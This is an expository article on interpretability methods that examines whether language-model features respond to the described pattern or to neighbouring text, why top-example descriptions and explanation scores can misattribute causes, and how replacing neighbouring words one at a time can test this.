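# Checking whether a neural network feature responds to the described pattern or to nearby text

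## What a feature is and how nearby text can be mistaken for its cause

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Interpretability researchers try to work out how such networks reach their predictions. They look inside the networks for features, which are single units whose activity rises and falls with something a person can name, such as a word, a grammatical form or a subject. To find out what a feature responds to, they usually read the passages on which it is most active and write a short description of what the passages share. But the words a reader notices in those passages may not be the ones that activate the feature.

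### From text to activation

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each token position has an internal state, called the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately and contains the neurons.

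A neuron is the simplest case of a feature. It takes one value, its activation, at every token position, and it fires where that value is high. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward to describe. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried a way round this on small models. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large stock. Each direction counts as a feature, and its activation is the amount of it in the sum. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did the same on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any given token. They compute the activation of feature i as

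f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here x is the internal state at one position, w_i is a list of learned weights, b_i is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces a negative result with zero. The word at that position affects the activation only through x, as does everything else the earlier layers have put in x.

In practice, people interpret a feature by looking at where its activation peaks. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) assume that the token with the highest activation in a passage is the representative one for interpreting the neuron. This token, called the firing token, shows where the feature fired but not why.

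### How an earlier word gets into the state

Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. In Elhage and colleagues' account, each head first multiplies the state at every position by a matrix to get a "value vector" for that position. It then forms a weighted sum of the value vectors at the current and earlier positions, with weights computed from the states. Finally, it multiplies that sum by another matrix and adds the result to the state at the current position. When an earlier token gets a large weight, information from it ends up in the state of a later one.

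Now take an invented feature. In "She flew to Paris", suppose that a head puts most of its weight, at the position of "Paris", on "flew" and "to", and that the feature's weights line up with what the head copies. With invented numbers, the embedding of "Paris" contributes 0.3 to the product w · x, the copied material contributes 7.2, and the constant b is −0.5. The activation is 7.0. In "He flew to Oslo" it is 0.2 + 7.2 − 0.5 = 6.9. The feature fires on the city both times, and the city has almost nothing to do with it. (Real states divide less neatly than this, because the MLPs in between mix a position's own material with what attention has copied in.)

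Real features do depend on earlier text in this way. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that fires on the second occurrence of a token if "board" followed the first. In "blackboard: shared black", it fires on the final "black". A list of the tokens it fires on would look random, since any token that came before "board" earlier in the text can trigger it. Foote and colleagues found a neuron that fires on many unrelated tokens, provided they belong to a sequence that is being repeated.

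### Later words cannot be the cause

Most current language models work from left to right. A mask prevents each position from attending to later ones, because a model that had access to the next token during training would have nothing to predict. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) states that the token at position i can attend only to positions j ≤ i. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) writes the output at position i as a function of only the tokens x_1, …, x_i. The same limit applies to a feature's activation, so changing any word after the token where the feature fires does not change the activation there. The limit does not cover every model. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) points out that models like BERT commonly have no such mask and use context from both sides.

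Later words can still appear often beside a feature, because language is predictable and a feature may be active precisely because it helps the model predict what follows. Cunningham and colleagues describe a feature that fires on apostrophes. When they removed it from the state, the predicted probability of "s" as the next token dropped more than that of any other token. Someone who reads passages where this feature fires will presumably see many cases of "'s" and might well include the "s" in the description, even though the feature helps predict the "s" rather than responding to it.

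*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) presents a harder case, a feature active on "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth". The automatic description is about physical action or exertion, which fits the phrase badly. Based on the passages that activate the feature most strongly, the paper suggests that it fires for verbs that take a body part as an argument. That may well summarize the passages better, but "mouth" comes four words after "growing", so in a left-to-right model it can't have contributed to the activation on "growing". The cause must be "growing" itself or something before it, perhaps cues that a body part will be mentioned.

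### How a description is made

Automatic descriptions became common in 2023, when OpenAI's *language models can explain neurons in language models* presented GPT-4 explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the older GPT-2. OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2, kept the five on which a neuron's activation peaked highest, and asked GPT-4 what they had in common. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a version for SAE features. They recorded activations over 10 million tokens of text, then gave another language model 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed. They chose passages from the whole range of activation, not only the top.

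Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind typically look for correlations between a feature's activation and some property of the input. But people want a description to identify what causes the activation. *SAGE* (2025) defines the task as finding the input patterns that cause the feature to activate, and states that descriptions written in a single pass are often not tested empirically.

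For the invented feature, the describing model receives passages such as "flew to Paris", "flew to Oslo" and "flew to Lima", with the city marked each time. It writes "city names". This description matches the marked words, names a clear category and is true of every passage supplied. Rereading the passages won't expose the error, because they all contain both a city and "flew to".

*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) reports a real case of a similar mistake. A feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" was described only as "belt". Text that a language model wrote from this description did not activate the feature well. The description still scored high on natural passages, because the expression always contains the word "belt".

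### Five possible causes

A part of the input is necessary if the feature stops firing without it, and sufficient if the feature fires on it in otherwise unrelated text. Suppose an investigator knows only that a feature fires on the city in "flew to Paris" and "flew to Oslo". There are five candidate explanations, and they differ in which parts of the input are necessary and which are sufficient.

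| What makes the feature fire | City necessary? | City sufficient? | "flew to" necessary? | "flew to" sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firing token alone (the city) | yes | yes | no | no |
| The neighbour alone ("flew to") | no | no | yes | yes |
| Either one | no | yes | no | yes |
| Both together | yes | no | yes | no |
| The general topic (travel) | no | no | no | no |

Often the token a feature fires on, here the city, is the whole cause. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains that a token tends to activate a feature when the token's embedding lies along the direction given by the feature's weights. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) argues that SAE features are organised around the most common short token sequences in the input, with the most common tokens each taking up a whole feature. A description that names the firing token is therefore somewhat plausible before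 any testing.

If the nearby text alone makes the feature fire, as it does for the invented feature, the feature fires on whatever comes after "flew to". It would fire on "safety" in "flew to safety" but not on "Paris" in "a map of Paris". If either the nearby text or the described pattern is enough, the feature fires in both cases.

A feature can depend on both the token and the nearby text, for example by firing only on a city that follows "flew to". Cunningham and colleagues describe apostrophe features of this kind. One fires in words such as "don't" and "won't" and another in "I'll" and "they'll", so the apostrophe alone doesn't determine which one fires. For every neuron in a six-layer model, Foote and colleagues built a lookup table from tokens to activations that ignored context, and used it to predict firing on held-out passages. In the first layer 45% of the predicted firings were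 real, and in the last layer only 20% were. These percentages probably exaggerate the role of context, because a single strong activation is enough to enter a token in the table. Even so, the drop suggests that the token alone explains less of a neuron's firing in deeper layers.

The last possibility is that no particular word matters. Kissane and colleagues describe features that track the topic of the whole text, such as pets. A travel feature like this would fire on "Paris" in a passage full of airports and luggage, and would still fire if you removed "flew to" or replaced "Paris" with "suitcase". The "no" in the table for "flew to" assumes the passage has plenty of other travel words. In a four-word sentence, "flew to" may be the only sign of the topic, so removing it might stop the feature from firing.

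### Why a check needs both halves

Deleting words tests whether they are necessary for a feature to fire, and inserting them into unrelated text tests whether they are sufficient. Either test alone can mislead. If a feature fires on either the city or "flew to", it keeps firing when only one of them is deleted, so an investigator who only deletes will conclude that neither matters. If a feature needs both, it doesn't fire when only one is inserted, so an investigator who only inserts will reach the same wrong conclusion. And if deleting "flew to" stops the feature from firing, that result fits equally well with a feature that responds to "flew to" alone and one that needs both.

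Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make this point about experiments that overwrite a model's internal activations with ones saved from a run on different text. The components such an experiment shows to be necessary and those it shows to be sufficient are usually not complements, and neither property implies the other. Their made-up example is close to the Paris one. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there turns the mixture into the prediction "Prize". The neuron's top passages would show it firing on "Peace". Replacing only "Nobel", then only "Peace", shows which component depends on which word. The same logic supports test sentences that vary a claimed pattern and the text near it independently.

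Tests of sufficiency can also find causes that no stored passage contains. *From Input to Output* (2026) studied one feature for which *Neuronpedia*, a public collection of features, held 45 example passages, dominated by the word "the". A scan of the model's whole vocabulary in short templates found 22 tokens that activated the feature, none of which occurred in those passages.

People use descriptions to decide what to do with a feature, so a wrong description can lead to a faulty monitor or edit. A monitor raises an alarm when the feature fires, and an edit forces the feature's activation up or down to change what the model does. Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. With the invented "city names" feature, a monitor for mentions of cities would miss "a map of Paris" and go off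 at "flew to safety". An edit meant to suppress talk of cities would disturb sentences about flying and leave most mentions of cities unchanged. Errors matter more when the description claims something more significant, such as reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that many candidate "reasoning" features draw most of their activation from a small set of tokens, so a reasoning monitor built on one of them might only detect a few common words.

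## Why top examples and explanation scores can name the wrong part of the text

A language model describes the marked tokens in a feature's top passages, and researchers usually score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activation on other passages. Every step, from choosing the passages to scoring the description, can fail to separate the pattern the feature responds to from text that appears near it. The scoring step matters most because nobody can check thousands of descriptions by hand, so a high score is often the only reason to trust one.

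### What the describing model gets to see

Choosing passages by peak activation can make a slight preference look like a rule. In the invented example of "flew to Paris", the words "flew to" contributed 7.2 to the activation and the city only 0.2 or 0.3. If "safety" contributes nothing, the activation is 6.7 in "They flew to safety" and 6.9 or 7.0 when a city follows. The feature responds almost equally to both, but if the corpus has enough sentences about flights to cities, they fill the top of the list and "flew to safety" never reaches the describing model.

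Real pipelines are very selective. Puri and colleagues draw their examples from the 1,000 sentences with the highest peaks, out of about 89 million. When they raised the number of examples per SAE feature from 5 to 50, their measure of how well text written from the description activates the feature rose only from 0.56 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect. This is probably because the highest-activating passages tend to contain the same nearby text, so the fiftieth example is no better than the fifth at separating that text from the pattern. Sampling from the whole range of activation, as Paulo and colleagues did in 2024, should include more cases like "flew to safety".

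The marks then direct the describing model to the firing token, and many prompts also instruct it to focus on that token. The prompt in Puri and colleagues' appendix asks for the common features of the highlighted tokens, "ignoring broader sentence context unless absolutely necessary", and tells the model to avoid relying on anything after the highlighted token. A model that follows both instructions has little left to describe except the highlighted token.

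Such a prompt is reasonable because the firing token often is the cause, and without it a model may summarise the topic of the passages instead. But the exception for necessary context is hard to apply when every passage contains both a city and "flew to".

### Three scores and what each can detect

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, describe three common ways to score a description. In each, a second language model, the judge, reads the description and tries to predict the feature's behaviour.

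In simulation, the method that OpenAI used in 2023, the judge predicts how strongly the feature fires at each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

r = (1/n) Σ (a_i − μ_a)(c_i − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c)

Here a_i is the real activation at token i, c_i is the judge's prediction, n is the number of tokens, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each list. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations. Simulation takes a lot of compute and needs a fairly capable judge, so later pipelines often use two simpler tasks. In detection, the judge predicts only whether any token in the passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, the judge predicts whether the feature fires on a highlighted token in the passage.

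Detection produces one answer for the whole passage, so it carries no information about which part of the passage mattered. For "She flew to Paris", a judge with the description "city names" answers yes. So does a judge with the description "the phrase 'flew to'", and so would one with "female pronouns". All three are right. The descriptions come apart only on passages that contain one of these things without the others, as in this invented set:

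| Passage | Does the feature fire? | Does "city names" predict that it fires? |
|---|---|---|
| "She flew to Paris" | yes | yes |
| "The soup was cold" | no | no |
| "a map of Paris" | no | yes |
| "They flew to safety" | yes | no |

If the sample contains only passages like the soup and the flight to Paris, "city names" gets a perfect detection score.

Fuzzing does better at locating the firing token. In "She flew to Paris", a judge given the explanation "city names" correctly answers no when "flew" is highlighted and yes when "Paris" is highlighted. The explanation "female pronouns" would fail this test. But the judge's correct answers don't show that the feature fires on "Paris" because of the two words before it, "flew to".

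Worse, fuzzing can penalise a description that names the real cause. A judge who reads "the phrase 'flew to'" will probably answer yes when "flew" is highlighted and no when "Paris" is, and will be wrong both times because the feature fires on the city. Simulation has the same bias, since this judge would predict high activation on "flew" and "to" and low activation on the city. To score well, the description has to be something like "whatever word follows 'flew to'", which gives both the cause and where the feature fires. Few describing models will write that when their prompt tells them to ignore context.

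Fuzzing could in principle expose the mistake. In "From Rome she flew to Paris", a judge given the explanation "city names" would wrongly expect the feature to fire on a highlighted "Rome". But this works only if "Rome" is highlighted, and in a 32-token passage, a wrong highlight placed at random among the 31 other tokens lands on it about 3% of the time.

The same limit applies to scores in general. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show that almost all published scores depend only on the feature's activations over a set of inputs and the labels marking where the described concept is present. If cities and "flew to" occur in exactly the same test passages, both descriptions give the same passage-level labels and therefore the same score, whatever the formula. Distinguishing between them requires different test passages.

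### Why ten passages rarely contain the case that matters

In the first large check of automatic descriptions, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose GPT-4 descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Those 1,700 descriptions were about the highest-scoring 0.6% of all that OpenAI had published.

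They built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For one set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each. For the other, they searched a large corpus for token sequences that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each fitted the description. They then computed

precision = (sequences that fit the description and activate the neuron) / (all sequences that fit the description)

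recall = (sequences that fit the description and activate the neuron) / (all sequences that activate the neuron)

Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50, and the F1 score (their harmonic mean) 0.56. So even among the best-scoring descriptions, about a third of the sequences that should have activated the neuron did not. Descriptions assigned to neurons at random had an F1 of zero, so the real ones did contain information. The test was somewhat strict, because it counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI claimed only that a description scoring 0.8 covered most of a neuron's strongest activity. This strictness probably lowered recall more than precision.

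How can a description with a simulation score above 0.8 be wrong so often? Huang and colleagues point to the sampling. OpenAI computed the score on ten passages, five with the highest activations and five drawn at random. Take a neuron that fires only on "2000" and a description that claims "2000 and 2001". The top five passages all contain "2000" and agree with the description. Only a random passage that happens to contain "2001" can show the error. If a share p of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

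1 − (1 − p)^5 ≈ 5p for small p

If p is 0.1%, this probability is 0.5%, so the description keeps a perfect score in 199 out of 200 draws even though its precision is only one half. It would take about 3,000 random passages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one "2001".

The same argument applies to neighbours if we replace "2001" with any passage that contains the claimed pattern without its neighbour. For the feature that responds to "under someone's belt" and has the description "belt", testing the description requires a passage about a leather belt or a conveyor belt. If such passages make up 0.1% of the corpus (an invented figure), the chance of drawing one is again 0.5%.

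City names are more common, so the invented "flew to" feature is a harder test of the argument. Suppose that 5% of passages mention a city that doesn't follow "flew to". The chance of drawing at least one such passage among the five random ones is then 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. But one is not enough to give the description a low score, because the score is a correlation over all 640 tokens in the sample (ten passages of 64 tokens). For simplicity, suppose activations and predictions are either 0 or 1, and the feature fires on five tokens, one in each top passage. A judge given the description "city names" predicts those five correctly and wrongly predicts a sixth, the city in the random passage. The correlation is still 0.91. It falls to 0.84 with two wrong predictions and to 0.79 with three. If no passage has more than one stray city, the chance of drawing three or more is about 0.1%. The wrong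 description therefore scores above 0.8 in about 999 draws out of 1,000, even if the feature is inactive on nearly all mentions of cities in the corpus.

Huang and colleagues avoid this by sampling from the description itself, so that about half of the test sentences for "2000 and 2001" contain "2001". With this method, they found that a neuron described as "days of the week" also fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when the word "on" came before them. The days that failed to activate it had no "on" before them, as in "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery". A reader of the top passages would presumably have seen many cases of "on Monday" and "on Friday" and overlooked the preposition. The preposition may not be the whole cause, since the paper also lists "every Wednesday evening" as a correct case for this description.

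A language model asked to use "Friday" in a sentence will often write "on Friday", so its sentences may not separate the pattern from the nearby text. A test set addresses this more directly if it deliberately includes close negative examples, in which the pattern is present but the feature does not activate.

The precision of 0.64 doesn't measure how common neighbour errors are, because most of the unexpected firings that Huang and colleagues examined came from neurons that responded to some other coherent group of inputs unrelated to the description. In at least 6 of 100 descriptions that they inspected by hand, the neuron fired on the opposite of the described concept. A neuron described as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" fired about as strongly on "drastic" in "had a drastic impact on the economy" as on "negligible" in the same place. Smallness is clearly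 not the cause, but the two sentences share every other word, so the neuron could be responding to adjectives of size or to whatever comes between "had a" and "impact".

Vague wording makes such errors harder to catch. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to". If a feature fires on "Facebook" after "on", a lenient judge might accept that as a match for "words related to scheduling". No sample of passages will refute a description if nobody can say what it excludes.

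### What later evaluations found

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the explanation scores by damaging labels that correctly fit a unit. In the missing labels test, they deleted a random half of the positive labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding them to random inputs, which imitates a description that is too broad. A usable score should drop in both tests. They counted a score as passing if it dropped for more than 90% of the units.

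Correlation passed both tests when the researchers sampled inputs uniformly. On the extra labels test, it dropped for 99.9% of real units. When they filled half the sample with top-activating inputs, as OpenAI's method does, it dropped for only 60%. They offer this as the reason the descriptions that Huang and colleagues examined had high scores but modest F1. In a separate comparison, they used units whose function they knew in advance and checked how well each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation reached 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

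The common practice of looking at the top passages and asking whether the description fits them did worst on the extra labels test, where it never detected the added labels. In the framework's terms, this practice measures only recall, the share of firing inputs that contain the concept, and "city names" has excellent recall on a list of flights to cities. Oikarinen and colleagues found that nearly every score could detect an overly broad description for simulated units that fire on more than 10% of inputs. Many scores lost this ability as firing became rarer, and SAE features are designed to fire rarely.

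Oikarinen and colleagues class spurious correlation, where the top inputs share a concept that doesn't always activate the unit, as a description that is too broad. That fits a feature that fires only on cities after "flew to", but it only partly fits the invented feature, for which "city names" is both too broad (it includes "a map of Paris") and too narrow (it leaves out "flew to safety"). A score that responds to both errors, such as F1 or uniform correlation, is therefore safer, provided the sample contains both kinds of passage.

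The framework that Puri and colleagues built, FADE, approaches the problem with four measures, three of which concern the input. For clarity, a language model writes new text from the description, and the measure compares the feature's activation on that text with its activation on ordinary text:

clarity = |2 · P(a_c > a_n) − 1|

Here P(a_c > a_n) is the share of pairs in which the written text activates the feature more than the ordinary text does. If this share is 75%, clarity is 0.5. Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural passages, after a judge has sorted them by whether they express the concept. Purity uses the same sorted passages to measure whether strong activations occur only where the concept is present.

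Responsiveness and purity use the highest activation anywhere in a passage and a single rating for the whole passage, so, like detection, they can't show which part of the passage activated the feature. Clarity is the measure most likely to reveal a response to nearby text, because newly written text about cities will often leave out "flew to". A feature with good responsiveness, good purity and poor clarity may therefore be responding to nearby text. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features with this pattern of scores in Gemma 2 2B. Their descriptions were close to the right concept but too imprecise to produce text that activated the features. For the public descriptions on Neuronpedia, average clarity was 0.43 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.29 for one with about 65,000, while responsiveness barely changed (0.67 and 0.64). A larger SAE tends to split concepts more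 finely, and the finer version may well differ from the coarse one only in the context it requires. Low clarity doesn't prove that a feature depends on context, since a vague description would also lower it.

FADE (Puri et al.) gives a more recent reason for caution about simulation. Among published neuron descriptions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than average, and worse purity.

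Another response is to drop the description. Paulo and Belrose show a judge four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, with tokens highlighted in all five, and ask which is the intruder. Human judges found it 64% of the time over 105 features, against 20% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for individual features had a correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. The test measures whether a feature's passages have something recognisable in common, but not what they have in common. An answer counts as correct whether the judge picked the intruder because it lacks a city or because it lacks "flew to".

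### The neighbour on the right

In the examples so far, the nearby text came before the token on which the feature fires. The next word can also make a description wrong, as it might for the apostrophe feature that helps the model predict "s".

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* shows how to find such features from the model's weights, without any text. When a feature is active, the SAE adds a fixed list of numbers, the feature's decoder vector, to its reconstruction of the internal state. At the end of the model, a matrix called the unembedding converts the state into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, which is a raw score for how likely that token is to come next. Multiplying the two gives the tokens that the feature promotes:

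l = FinalNorm(W_dec) · W_U

W_dec is the feature's decoder vector, W_U is the unembedding, and FinalNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before the unembedding. For feature 7099 at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, the top ten tokens are nearly all forms of "your" or its equivalents in languages such as Thai and Korean.

Imagine that a feature of this kind fires just before "your", on "protect" in "protect your account", on "update" in "update your details" and on "about" in "tell us about your visit". These words have no meaning in common, and the passages come from help pages and feedback forms, so a describing model might well write "customer service language". That description leaves out the next word, "your", which all the passages share, and the earlier wording that causes the activation by making "your" likely.

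Explanation scores do little to reveal this error. In detection and fuzzing, the judge usually sees text on both sides of the firing token. If the description says "words that come before 'your'", the judge can find "your" to the right of the token and answer correctly. The description then scores well because of text the model had not yet processed when the feature fired. A passage that leads up to "your" but continues with a different word would reveal the error, but random sampling is no more likely to find such a passage than one about conveyor belts.

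A feature's effect on its promoted tokens shows up in the model's output as well as in the weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* reports that, in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, switching off a feature at the position where it peaked changed the logit of its top promoted token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Switching off a comparison feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar size changed the same logit by about 0.1 or less.

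Weights can also mislead. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into embeddings and to score them at the output, so a decoder vector that points at "your" could belong to a feature that fires on "your" rather than one that predicts it. Only checking where the feature fires can settle which it is. Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices. Its early layers have many features that clearly recognise particular input tokens and almost none that clearly promote particular output tokens, but the share that promote output tokens rises to more than half at the last layer. The word after the one a feature fires on is therefore more likely to cause confusion for late features than for early ones.

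Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. For each feature, they listed the 100 tokens it promotes most and the 100 it suppresses most, then looked for features where at least 90% of either list began with the same character. They found 114 at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. One is tied to tokens that begin with R, another to tokens that begin with M, and some are narrower, such as one for tokens that begin with "br". Twenty-one of the 114 fire on more than 10% of all tokens, and these make up a fifth of all the features that fire that often.

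The highlighted words would not reveal this. The token before a word in R can be "the", "a", "very" or almost anything else, so a describing model that concentrates on the highlights has no shared word or meaning to find. The description "fires before a word in R" would also be wrong, because the R feature is active on 16% of tokens, and a word in R presumably comes next far less often than that. Sun and colleagues identified these features by their effect on the output, and the weights they used don't directly show which earlier text activates the features.

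## Replacing neighbouring words one at a time

A random sample of passages will rarely include one that shows a feature's description is wrong, but anyone who can run the model can make such a passage by changing a single word in one where the feature fires. If the activation drops sharply, that word mattered in that passage.

### The procedure

Start with a passage on which the feature fires, and note the firing token and its activation. Replace one token, run the model again and read the activation at the same position. Then restore the original token and move on to the next, up to and including the firing token. The importance of token k is

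I_k = 1 − a_k / a

where a is the original activation and a_k is the activation with token k replaced. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, use this formula to decide which words belong in an automatic summary of a neuron. An importance of 0 means the replacement made no difference, and 1 means the feature stopped firing. A negative value means the activation rose.

This example uses the invented "city names" feature again, with a longer sentence and new invented numbers. Each number is the activation at the last word.

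| Passage | Activation | Importance of the replaced word |
|---|---|---|
| "Last summer she flew to Paris" | 8.0 | |
| "Last summer she referred to Paris" | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| "Last summer she flew to safety" | 7.6 | 0.05 |

Two extra runs of the model are enough to put "city names" in serious doubt. (One passage could be a fluke, so it makes sense to repeat the test on ten or twenty.)

The last row replaces the firing token itself, so the activation has to be read at the replacement, "safety". If the replacement splits into several tokens, the last one is the best place to read the activation, because only there can it reflect the whole word.

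Replacing a word can move the activation to another position, so the other positions should be checked too. Suppose someone replaces "Paris" with "the coast". The feature fires on the first noun after "flew to", which is now one place to the right, so the activation is 0.9 on "the" and 7.4 on "coast". Measuring only the original position gives "Paris" an importance of 0.89, which wrongly seems to support the description. Foote and colleagues compute the importance of each token for the activation at every other position, which would catch this error. Taking the highest activation anywhere in the new passage is riskier, since an unrelated part of the passage may activate the feature too. Each position needs to be compared with its own value in the original.

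The formula is a ratio, so when the original activation is small, even a tiny change can give a high importance. A fall from 0.2 to 0.1 has an importance of 0.5 but probably means nothing. Reporting both activations next to the ratio lets readers spot these cases.

### What to put in the gap

The simplest option is to delete the word. Deleting "flew" leaves "Last summer she to Paris", but it also moves every later token one position to the left, and a transformer's computations depend on position. The text around the gap may also split into tokens differently. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) gives both effects as reasons not to delete. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) shows an example in which deleting a token changed the attention among the remaining tokens more than replacing it with a marker for unknown words did.

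Deletion and replacement can give opposite results. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied ten-token prompts, mostly gibberish, that an algorithm had found to make Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation. They deleted every token they could without changing the continuation, then tried 10,000 common tokens in place of each remaining one. About 76% of the remaining tokens had at least one substitute that preserved the continuation, and some had hundreds. The continuation could therefore depend on having a token in that position without requiring that exact token. This experiment measured continuations rather than features, but a feature could well behave the same way. For example, a feature that fires on whatever word is two places after "flew" would stop firing on "Paris" in "flew to Paris" if you deleted "to", but would keep firing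 if you changed "to" to "over".

Replacing a word with a padding token keeps the other words in position. Padding is filler that brings texts to the same length so that a model can process them together. Models normally ignore it, so they haven't learned to process it as input. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, put up to 128 padding tokens in front of prompts and made ten chat models treat them as real input. The internal states shifted substantially in two Llama 2 models and two small Qwen models, while the Gemma models were robust to the padding. Padding may therefore be a fairly neutral replacement in some models but disruptive in others. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) also warns against using the markers for the beginning or end of a text as filler, since they can act as attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of the text's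 content. In Qwen, the padding token is also the end marker, so it carries the same risk.

A random replacement word appears in the model's training data, but it can produce a phrase that doesn't, such as "she turnip to Paris". The word's own meaning can also affect the feature. For example, "airport" may make a travel feature fire more strongly than the original word did, so the test needs more than one random word.

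Substitutes from a masked language model read much better. A model such as BERT learns to fill in blanks, and might replace "flew" with "moved", "drove" or "returned". But words that fit the context tend to resemble the one they replace. If the feature responds to any verb of travel, "drove to Paris" will keep it active and "flew" will wrongly look unimportant.

This gets worse the more predictable the word is. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, examined a method that averages a classifier's output over BERT's substitutes, weighted by their probability. In "hot air balloons", BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The average therefore comes almost entirely from the original sentence, and the importance of "hot" is near zero whether or not the classifier relies on it. When they scrambled weights in the classifier, three separate times, the score stayed near zero. This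 is a serious weakness for checking neighbouring words, because a neighbour is by definition a word that often appears with the claimed pattern. If you mask "under" in "under her belt", BERT will probably predict "under" again.

The obvious fix is to exclude the original word and choose substitutes without regard to context. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes the argument that removing a word should break its dependence on the rest of the text, so its substitute should come from an independent distribution.

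Replacing a word with an average embedding, the mean of many tokens' embeddings, avoids choosing a particular substitute. But no token has that embedding, and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) warns that zeros and averages can feed a model artificial information, as a uniform grey patch does in an image. The model is also nonlinear, so its response to the average of twenty words is not the average of its responses to each word. Averaging the responses takes twenty runs instead of one, but the result is much easier to interpret.

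Another method leaves the text unchanged and blocks attention to the word. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* blocks it from every position that could attend to the word. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses less compute by blocking attention only from the token under study and rescaling the remaining attention weights. The paper acknowledges that this ignores information the tokens in between have already taken from the word. In "flew to Paris", the state at "to" may contain information from "flew", in which case blocking only the attention from "Paris" to "flew" would understate the importance of "flew".

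For most checks, the best choice is probably a handful of real words with the same part of speech and the same number of tokens, some close in meaning to the original and some far from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing "flew" with "sailed" leaves the activation at 7.1 and "drove" leaves it at 6.8, while "referred" leaves it at 1.0 and "listened" at 0.8. The investigator then knows that the cause is a verb of travel, not "flew" in particular, which no single replacement could have shown.

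### Does the fall only show that the text is damaged?

All of these replacements produce text unlike the model's training data, so a fall in activation might reflect the damage to the text rather than the loss of the word. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, believed they were the first to raise this problem for language. In their example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive, which drops to 0.890 when a padding token replaces the second comma. The comma carries almost no sentiment, so the drop probably reflects the damage to the text.

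*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) credits Hooker and colleagues with the sharpest earlier version of this objection, that nobody can tell whether performance falls because information is missing or because the input is strange. Hase and colleagues partly disagree. They argue that there is no ambiguity for a particular trained model, because replacing the word changed the output. They object instead that a model's response to input unlike its training data depends heavily on chance factors such as its random starting weights, while people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned.

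This seems right to me as far as it goes for classifiers, and it carries over to features.

A fall in activation on "she turnip to Paris" shows only how the feature behaves on broken sentences.

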